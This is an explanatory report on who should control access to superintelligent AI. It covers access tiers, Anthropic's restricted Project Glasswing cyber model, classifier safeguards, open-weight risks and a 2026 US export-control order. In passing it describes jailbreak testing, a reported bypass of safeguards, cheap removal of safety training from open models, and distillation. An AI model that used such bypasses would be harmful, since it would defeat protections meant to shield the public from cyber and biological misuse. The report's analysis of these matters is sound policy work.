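# Who should control access to superintelligent AI, and what rules on cost and access have been proposed

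## What superintelligence is, and what it means to control access to it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists yet, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to build one. If they succeed, someone will have to decide who may use it, for which purposes and at what price. The companies currently make most of these decisions for existing AI systems, though governments have begun to intervene. Politicians, scholars and the companies have proposed competing rules, ranging from a duty to serve all customers on equal terms to a treaty that would forbid building superintelligence.

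There is no agreed test for superintelligence. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...", a definition that reappears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a similar threshold. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, set a much higher one. Their system would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. They also concede that a machine that only matched experts in every field would arguably be a form of superintelligence. A law that took effect "at superintelligence" would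 have to specify which threshold it meant, and AI may reach these thresholds years apart.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability existing at the time, so the label moves from one model to the next. Legislators want a measurable criterion and have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53, a transparency law of 2025, covers developers (the companies that train models) whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that computation becomes a less reliable measure of capability as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed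 for a given result by a factor of three each year, an estimate that Genewein and colleagues use, then matching a model that only just crosses California's threshold today will take a ninth of the computation in two years, which is well below the threshold.

The systems of late 2026 are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as superintelligence. The results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. AI systems also moved a 500,000-line software project from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafted the patches. Progress is uneven, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, calls OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier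 model but judges it a step back in many forms of usefulness. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts who think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027, while Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is sceptical that AI will rapidly improve itself. The only practical evidence on controlling access to superintelligence therefore comes from attempts to control access to today's models, and nobody knows how much of it will hold for a system that can outthink the people who run it.

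### Kinds of access

"Access" to a model can mean several different things. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven. Five kinds of access matter for questions of control.

Most people use AI through a finished product, an app or website built on a model, such as the image generator Midjourney. The user types a request and receives a result, and the company decides everything else.

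Customers can do more with access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests over the internet to a model whose weights stay on the provider's servers. Anthropic sold Claude 4 this way. A business can build its own product on the API, but it cannot inspect the model or take it elsewhere. Providers measure and price use in tokens, which are small units of text (a short word or part of a longer one).

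Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example. The altered model normally stays on the provider's machines, but the provider has less control over it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers used a closed model's fine-tuning service to remove its safety training. A provider that notices a customer doing this can still close the account.

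That remedy disappears when someone else holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Meta published the weights of Llama 4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek those of R1, for anyone to download. Publication lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt a model to a minority language, or test it for flaws that its maker missed. But nobody can recall the copies. A company that hosts a model can watch how customers use it, slow them down, cut them off, repair the model or retire it. Toh and Jain note that it can do none of this with a copy that leaves its servers. Safety training offers little protection after that. In one experiment they cite, researchers undid it in a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Limited sharing can also lead to unintended publication. *Democratising AI*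 (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and a week later they were on a public file-sharing network.

The remaining kind is the developer's own use of a model before release, or without any release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as use within the company that develops the system. Google's Flamingo, a model that handles images and text, never had outside users. This matters little with a weak model, but the developer of a superintelligence would have sole use of the most capable system in the world until it chose to release it. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Mark Zuckerberg calls leading labs keeping powerful models for themselves "the most dangerous scenario" for the balance of power. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026),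 most legal obligations begin when a company releases a system externally. However, *AI Behind Closed Doors* covers more than 20 legal texts and finds that "deploy" could include internal use in most of them, so existing law may already apply to some internal use, depending on how regulators and courts interpret the word.

### Where access can be controlled

Control is possible at five points between the chip factory and the user.

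| Point of control | What the holder can do | Who holds it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Grant or refuse the computing power to train and run models | Chip makers, cloud companies and developers with their own data centres; governments, through export controls |
| Weights | Keep, share or publish the model | The developer; for published weights, everyone with a copy |
| User accounts | Admit, vet, limit or expel users | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model |
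| Permitted uses | Forbid purposes, train the model to refuse, monitor requests | The developer, through its terms of use; legislators, through general law |
| Price | Set fees, free allowances and usage limits | The developer; for published weights, whoever hosts a copy |

One company can hold nearly every kind of control over access to AI. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and sells access to them, and only the control held by governments is separate.

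A developer that keeps a model's weights private decides who gets an account, what uses are allowed and what to charge. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) noted that a developer that publishes the weights can no longer set rules of use or collect later fees. The supply of chips is then the only physical point of control left, and it weakens with time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A government that restricts chips can therefore delay the spread of a given capability for some years, but probably not for decades. Restrictions may be more effective for the most advanced models, if these continue to need far more computation than older ones.

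Controlling access through accounts allows finer distinctions between users than controlling it through chips. *After the Award* (2026) lists access programmes for academic researchers, including Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. A developer that verifies its users can offer a biologist something it withholds from the public. But the company must then know who its users are, which makes private or anonymous use harder.

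### Four powers that are easily confused

People arguing about "who controls AI" tend to conflate four powers: deciding whether a system is built, who may use it, what users may do with it, and what they pay. Different people or organizations can hold these powers, and a rule about one may not affect the others.

Control over what developers may build comes before any question of access. Toh and Jain distinguish a "Capability Boundary", which limits what developers may build or deploy at all, from an "Accessibility Boundary", which limits who may obtain the systems below it. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority that could inspect any project above some threshold of capability or computing power. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called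 on AI labs in November 2026 to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such limits would apply to a developer even if no outsider ever had access to its model.

Choosing who can use a system is a separate matter. Anthropic did so in Project Glasswing, and the US government sought the same power with its export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026. People who are given access may still face limits on how they use it, and the companies differ somewhat on those limits. Meta wants agents that pursue each person's own goals, within legal and safety boundaries. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, also promises users broad latitude, but can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

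Of the four, price could turn out to matter most. Genewein and colleagues write that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Someone who can afford a million copies could do far more than someone who can afford one, even if both have the same permission to use it. Meta proposes free versions for billions of people and a "dynamic auction" for anyone who wants to pay for more computing power. Its essay promises buyers the lowest possible price, but in an auction with a limited supply, the buyers with the largest budgets could still take the largest share.

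Seger and colleagues illustrate why the powers need separating with the example of an AI drug-discovery tool. Few people would gain much from running the tool themselves, and anyone could use it to design toxins. A designated operator could run it under tight limits while the resulting medicines went to everyone who needed them. It is equally possible for everyone to have access while few people benefit, since a right to use superintelligence is worth little to someone who cannot pay for it.

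### What the dispute is about

Three concerns motivate nearly every proposal. The first is misuse, that someone with access will break into critical computer systems, design a pathogen or do comparable harm. The second is concentration of power, that the few who control superintelligence will no longer need anyone else's consent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this the risk of human takeover. The third is fairness, that the gains will go to owners and rich customers while everyone else bears the harms, such as lost jobs.

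A remedy for one of these problems can easily worsen another. If only vetted organisations may use the strongest models, misuse becomes harder but power gathers in fewer hands. Meta denies that this trade-off exists in the long run, arguing that everybody's systems become harder to attack when everybody has a superintelligent security expert. The essay making this argument was awkwardly timed, coming out days after a Meta model had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. The argument is plausible for software, where a defender can use the same model to find and close a hole before an attacker arrives. It is weaker for biology, because nobody can patch a human body overnight, and Zuckerberg's own answer there relies on controls over physical materials and faster approval of treatments.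 Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, takes a middle position that seems easier to defend. Ball argues that the balance is wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm millions, and also if individuals lack broad access to the tools they depend on. Deciding where to draw the line between the two is harder, and Ball does not claim to have done so.

### Four questions to ask of any scheme

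Toh and Jain describe three options for who decides how an AI system is classified. Developers can classify their own systems, which is quick but lacks independent checks. Legislators can set thresholds, which carries more authority but is slower and less precise. An independent body can certify systems against published tests, which is the option Toh and Jain prefer. Today developers mostly decide, and within a developer the decision may rest with very few people. Zuckerberg says the chief executives of all the frontier labs have "extensive authority over model releases". Meta is giving its board the power to approve the safety criteria.

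An access scheme may sort people by identity, nationality, purpose or ability to pay, or models by computation or tests of dangerous capability. Toh and Jain rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it serves, and its declared use and safety record. The strictest rating applies, so a developer cannot get looser rules by labelling a powerful model "educational". Publishing the criteria lets refused applicants check whether the decision-maker applied them.

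The political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability is useful for working out what appeal people should have when a gatekeeper denies them access. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies it to the different problem of AI systems that govern people, but it also fits human gatekeepers. Bovens's account requires transparency, answerability and the possibility of sanctions. People who are denied access should therefore be able to learn the reason, take the decision to a forum that can make the gatekeeper justify it, and know that whoever made a bad decision will face consequences. A complaints form that goes back to the same office provides at most transparency.

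Control over access includes control over price. Price here includes free allowances and usage caps as well as the fee per token, and who pays when the user does not. For an ordinary customer of a frontier model in late 2026, the developer decides on access, writes the terms, hears any complaint, and sets the price.

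## Developers choosing their users: Project Glasswing and the open-weight alternative

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to offer it to the public because the model could be used for hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Within weeks it found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

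Anthropic gave the model to organisations it selected, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included three large cloud companies (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom, and the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and to test their defences by staging attacks on themselves. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens received. It also donated $4 million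 to open-source security groups.

In June, about 150 more organisations joined from over 15 countries, including many in power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the common criterion is that a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among the new partners. Potential damage is a sensible criterion, but Anthropic made the estimates itself, and its announcement gives organisations it did not select no way to contest them.

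In October Anthropic began taking applications for access instead of inviting users. Until then, Mythos 5.1, the current version of the model, had been open only to certain US organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access for security professionals and moves Glasswing's members into one of them, Specialized Access. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), explains that the higher tiers block fewer requests but require stricter identity checks and security. Individual researchers can apply for the tier that covers defensive work, but only organisations can get the tier that covers simulated attacks.

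### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched a comparable scheme, Daybreak, on 12 May, according to *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* (Turner, 2026). The company had presented its approach as more open than Anthropic's. CyberScoop quotes an earlier OpenAI post arguing that nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI nonetheless decides who gets each level of access to Daybreak. *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* (Morris) describes the two levels in place since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for security work. Daybreak Red adds specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which will help to write working attacks. Security companies that want to build products on the models submit a form for OpenAI to review.

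The two companies differ more in how many people they have tried to reach, and how soon. In August, OpenAI signed up 16 major security vendors so that their customers could benefit without passing OpenAI's checks themselves (CyberScoop, *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*). In September, it committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, with priority for defenders short of resources (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). That is ten times Glasswing's original credits, although the two sums cover slightly different things.

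### One model, two products

In June Anthropic found a way to sell a Mythos-class model to everyone while keeping its most dangerous abilities for a few. Anthropic launched a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for risky requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train a rival model on Claude's answers, an older model called Opus 4.8 responds instead and the user receives a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity block, and only Glasswing partners could use it. Both cost $10 per million tokens in and $50 per million out, so the division between the two groups depended on who the user was and had nothing to do with money. (A US government order suspended both models later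 that month.)

The classifiers held up fairly well in early tests. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets round the safeguards, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot rule out such methods, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

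Caution also hindered legitimate users. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to the older model, so a cancer researcher without special approval got weaker help than a novelist did. An article on the launch, *Behold Mythos!*, adds that Fable 5 is designed to give worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. That limit may well have a safety purpose, but it also handicaps Anthropic's competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which consideration mattered more.

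Anthropic's assessment of its own safeguards has varied. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built the robust safeguards that general release would need, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. About a week later it launched Fable 5 and called the safeguards "robust enough". In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote in an essay, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The June and November statements are compatible if the standard rises with the model's capability, but each time Anthropic both set the standard and decided whether it had met it.

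*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which is separate from the release pause. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Internal limits matter for access because a company that paused public release but kept using the model internally would widen its own lead.

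### The argument for serving defenders first

The case for Glasswing depends on four premises. A new model makes it much easier to break into software. Other developers, some of them less careful, will soon have models just as good. In the meantime, maintainers of important software can use the model to repair flaws before attackers find them. And the developer can give the model to those maintainers without giving it to attackers. If all of this is true, restricted release makes almost everyone safer, including people who never use the model, because a repair to a web browser protects everyone who uses it.

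There is decent evidence that Mythos Preview changed what an attacker could do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of the UK institute's simulated cyberattacks. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic accepts that public models can find large numbers of them, though not the most sophisticated. If Schneier is right, attackers already had much of what Anthropic was withholding. The Firefox result counts against that, but it compares two Anthropic models on different versions of the browser, so it doesn't show how Mythos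 compares with other companies' models.

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which would give the first partners a head start of between eight and fourteen months in all. Nobody has measured the gap properly. The best available hint is a results table for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the late November version. On one hacking test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61%, level with Mythos 5.1 (61.7%) and well behind Mythos 5.2 (76.3%). The two laboratories ran different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that at least one rival had reached the level of Anthropic's previous version. A rival that also restricts its model does not end the defenders' head start, which lasts until somebody offers such a model without safeguards or publishes its weights.

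The argument is weakest on repair. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and foundations that maintain the code, who had fixed 75. The Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 confirmed fixes out of 1,596 reports of flaws of every severity, or about 6%.

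Those counts came well within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before a flaw becomes public, and some fixes go unannounced. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Over roughly the same period, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic explains that businesses were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. This complicates the case for restricted release, since it suggests that a shortage of people to make repairs limited fixes more than a lack of access to the best model did.

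Later figures do not resolve the matter. In *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around "legit" cyber use*, the blogger claudenews (2026) relays Anthropic's October count of 129,000 verified findings by Glasswing partners and points out that verified flaws have not necessarily been fixed. That same week, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Schneier also complains that Anthropic asks for trust while refusing to release details. Anthropic fairly answers that details of an unrepaired flaw would show attackers how to exploit it. For many flaws, it published a cryptographic hash of its report, a short code computed from the text, so that outsiders can later check that the report existed on the date claimed. The hash does not show that the flaw was real, and no published figure shows how many attacks the programme prevented.

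Glasswing had about 200 members in June, and Anthropic thought that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Members' customers also benefit from the repairs, as a hospital does when Microsoft fixes Windows. But the hospital gets no repairs for software it wrote itself, and the safeguards on Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work. Once an unfiltered model of similar strength is in circulation, attackers will have better tools than the hospital.

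Anthropic's most promising response was to share the model's results without sharing the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service in which a business customer submits its own code and gets back a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask the model for an attack, so the number of people who benefit can grow much faster than the number who can steer the model. However, someone must decide in advance which results are safe to share, and that is easier for software patches than for the output of a superintelligence that people would want to use for almost everything.

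The benefits of superintelligence would also spread differently. Glasswing's partners mostly gained software fixes, which they passed on to their users. A bank or technology company with privileged access to superintelligence for a year before general release could gain inventions, trading profits and political influence, and would not have to share any of them. Its rivals might be unable to catch up once they had access too.

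### Publishing the weights instead

Some people would give everyone the weights instead of limiting access to a selected group. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis complained about private gatekeepers in June 2026. Toh and Jain count NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, as favouring open weights, with Anthropic and OpenAI on the other side. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of the most capable systems, but they grant that open weights reduce dependence on a few providers and make it easier for new firms to enter the market.

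Critics of gatekeepers can object to several parts of Glasswing. Anthropic decides whose software matters most, what counts as legitimate security research and which subjects the public may raise with the strongest model. Three of its eleven launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also resell its models. They run so much of the world's software that any sensible list would include them, so their inclusion doesn't show whether Anthropic was trying to please its business partners. Mythos users must by default let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days. In the June suspension, businesses that had started to rely on Fable 5 lost it because a government gave an order to one company. No such order could have switched off a copy on their own machines.

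The same permanence is the main objection to open weights, since a developer that has made a mistake cannot take the model back. Toh and Jain add that testing a model before publication reveals little about what people will end up using. Others will retrain it, merge it with other models or connect it to tools, and nobody tests the results before they spread. Publishing the weights might also leave little protection against misuse. Fable 5's main defence is a set of classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside the model, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could run the model without them.

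Supporters of openness can reply that withholding a model only delays attackers. Anthropic itself forecasts that attackers will have this capability soon whatever the company does, and publication would at least give it to every defender at once. This is a serious reply for software, where the case for secrecy depends on using the delay to fix flaws, and the record on fixing them is mixed. That case also weakens as people fix more flaws, so a developer could reasonably withhold a model's weights this year and publish them later.

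The reply fails for biology, where defenders have no quick patch to apply. Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and that they did this better than specialised models without being trained for it. The skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Toh and Jain cite a 2024 US government report that found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended watching for change. Mythos looks like the kind of change the report recommended watching for.

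### Sorting models into tiers

Toh and Jain propose the Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM), based on the principle that access should narrow as capability, autonomy and potential harm increase. It would keep open weights for weaker systems and forbid them for the strongest.

| Tier | Intended for | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI for Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
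| 2. AI for Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registered users, with stricter checks for stronger models | Open or gated, depending on capability |
| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | Never public |

Glasswing resembles the third tier, except that under MAIAM a public body would assign the tiers. The scheme is also stricter than Anthropic's current practice. Fable 5 was ahead of other models on nearly all the benchmarks Anthropic tested and could work for long periods without supervision. Either fact would push it towards the third tier. Good safeguards can loosen the conditions within a tier but cannot move a model to a lower one. Under MAIAM, members of the public who could buy Fable 5 in June would have had to use a weaker model. Toh and Jain argue that a small model provides most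 of what a learner needs, which is probably true, but people also use AI to run businesses and to check what their doctors tell them.

A rule that narrows access as capability rises would also give superintelligence the fewest users. MAIAM's safeguards against abuse by those users are identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access, which are only as reliable as the body that administers them. The scheme would also need cooperation between countries. Toh and Jain would like a standards body to do for access what the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) does for internet protocols. But IETF standards are voluntary, and they work because computers that don't follow them cannot communicate with the rest of the network. A developer that published frontier weights in defiance of MAIAM would face no such penalty, and users in every other country could download them.

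## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that Friday afternoon. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

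Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. A passport check at login would not have been enough. As Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains, businesses build models into internal tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee may be using one without logging in to it.

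The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 US institutions, among them large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Customers worldwide regained access to it the next day.

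According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model returned with a new classifier that blocked, in over 99% of cases, a reported method of bypassing its safeguards. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and help in drafting a voluntary industry standard. No statute required any of this, but Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*.

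The government's influence over Mythos outlasted the order. After 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply foreign members of Glasswing, but it was still "coordinating" with the government about when they could return.

### The legal route

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so the department's reasoning is partly known. The underlying statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations.

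Under these regulations, an export can happen inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to China. This deemed-export rule is how an order about exports came to cover foreigners living in the United States. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

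BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can move faster by privately sending one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security, but it had never used one on an AI model.

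Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, and both fit the order awkwardly. One was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the order also applied to Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking ability gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

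The other ground was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the section requires (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the type of letter used to impose the controls did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

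### Weights, outputs and remote use

Whether export law covers "a model" depends on what the company is supposed to have exported. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities.

Model weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's control, so restricting them would affect foreign employees who handle them but not customers.

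Whether the export rules cover a model's outputs is a harder question. The regulations define "technology" as any information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If the law controls a type of attack software, an answer that explains how to write it might count as technology, and the user certainly receives the answer. This theory would support a ban on certain kinds of answers, but it gives less support to Lutnick's order, which named the two models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order did not specify any controlled item that the models' answers would help to produce.

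That leaves remote use, where a person sends a question over the internet and gets a reply. The order depended on treating this as an export, but BIS had said for years that similar services were not exports, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 on which the cloud industry still relies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, summarises the old position as allowing a company to let foreigners use software on its American server if they cannot download it or receive any code.

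The department could reply that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software does. A rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. This analogy is a good guide to how the regulations read now, but it is less persuasive as a reason for leaving them unchanged, since distillation may transfer much of what makes a frontier model valuable.

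A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS extend export controls to remote use that could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators from both parties had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, noted that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access. Both bills went to the Senate banking committee and were still pending at the end of June. By then, Lutnick had already used the power they were meant to create. The bills make his reading of the law harder to defend, but they don't prove that he lacked the power, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

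Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

### Two accounts of the same week

Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He called the result equivalent to a working cyber weapon and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the episode had also damaged trust.

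The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and belongs to Glasswing. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in a product it profits from, and this supports the government's case.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect safeguards were probably impossible. It argued that if a flaw of this size justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

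The available evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the flaw was. The company later reran the reported tasks and found that several weaker models could also do them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had billions of dollars at stake. The centre's findings from before 12 June could settle much of the argument, because Kessler named the centre when the House committee asked who assesses such risks for the government.

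Anthropic's conduct before the letter is less clear. Sacks alleged that the company had refused an earlier request to fix or withdraw the model, but its statement does not mention such a request. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick when his department had first raised the problem and whether the company had been given a chance to correct it. Anthropic built a fix in under three weeks. The government can cite this as proof that pressure worked, while Anthropic's defenders can argue that a phone call and a deadline would have achieved the same result.

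### Was the order justified?

A model that can find unknown flaws in the software of banks and power companies could do great damage within days if its safeguards failed, while writing a regulation and inviting comments takes months. An official who believed what Sacks described would have wanted to act that weekend, and the "is informed" letter was already available. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) oppose the order in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, but they agree that the danger could in principle justify export controls.

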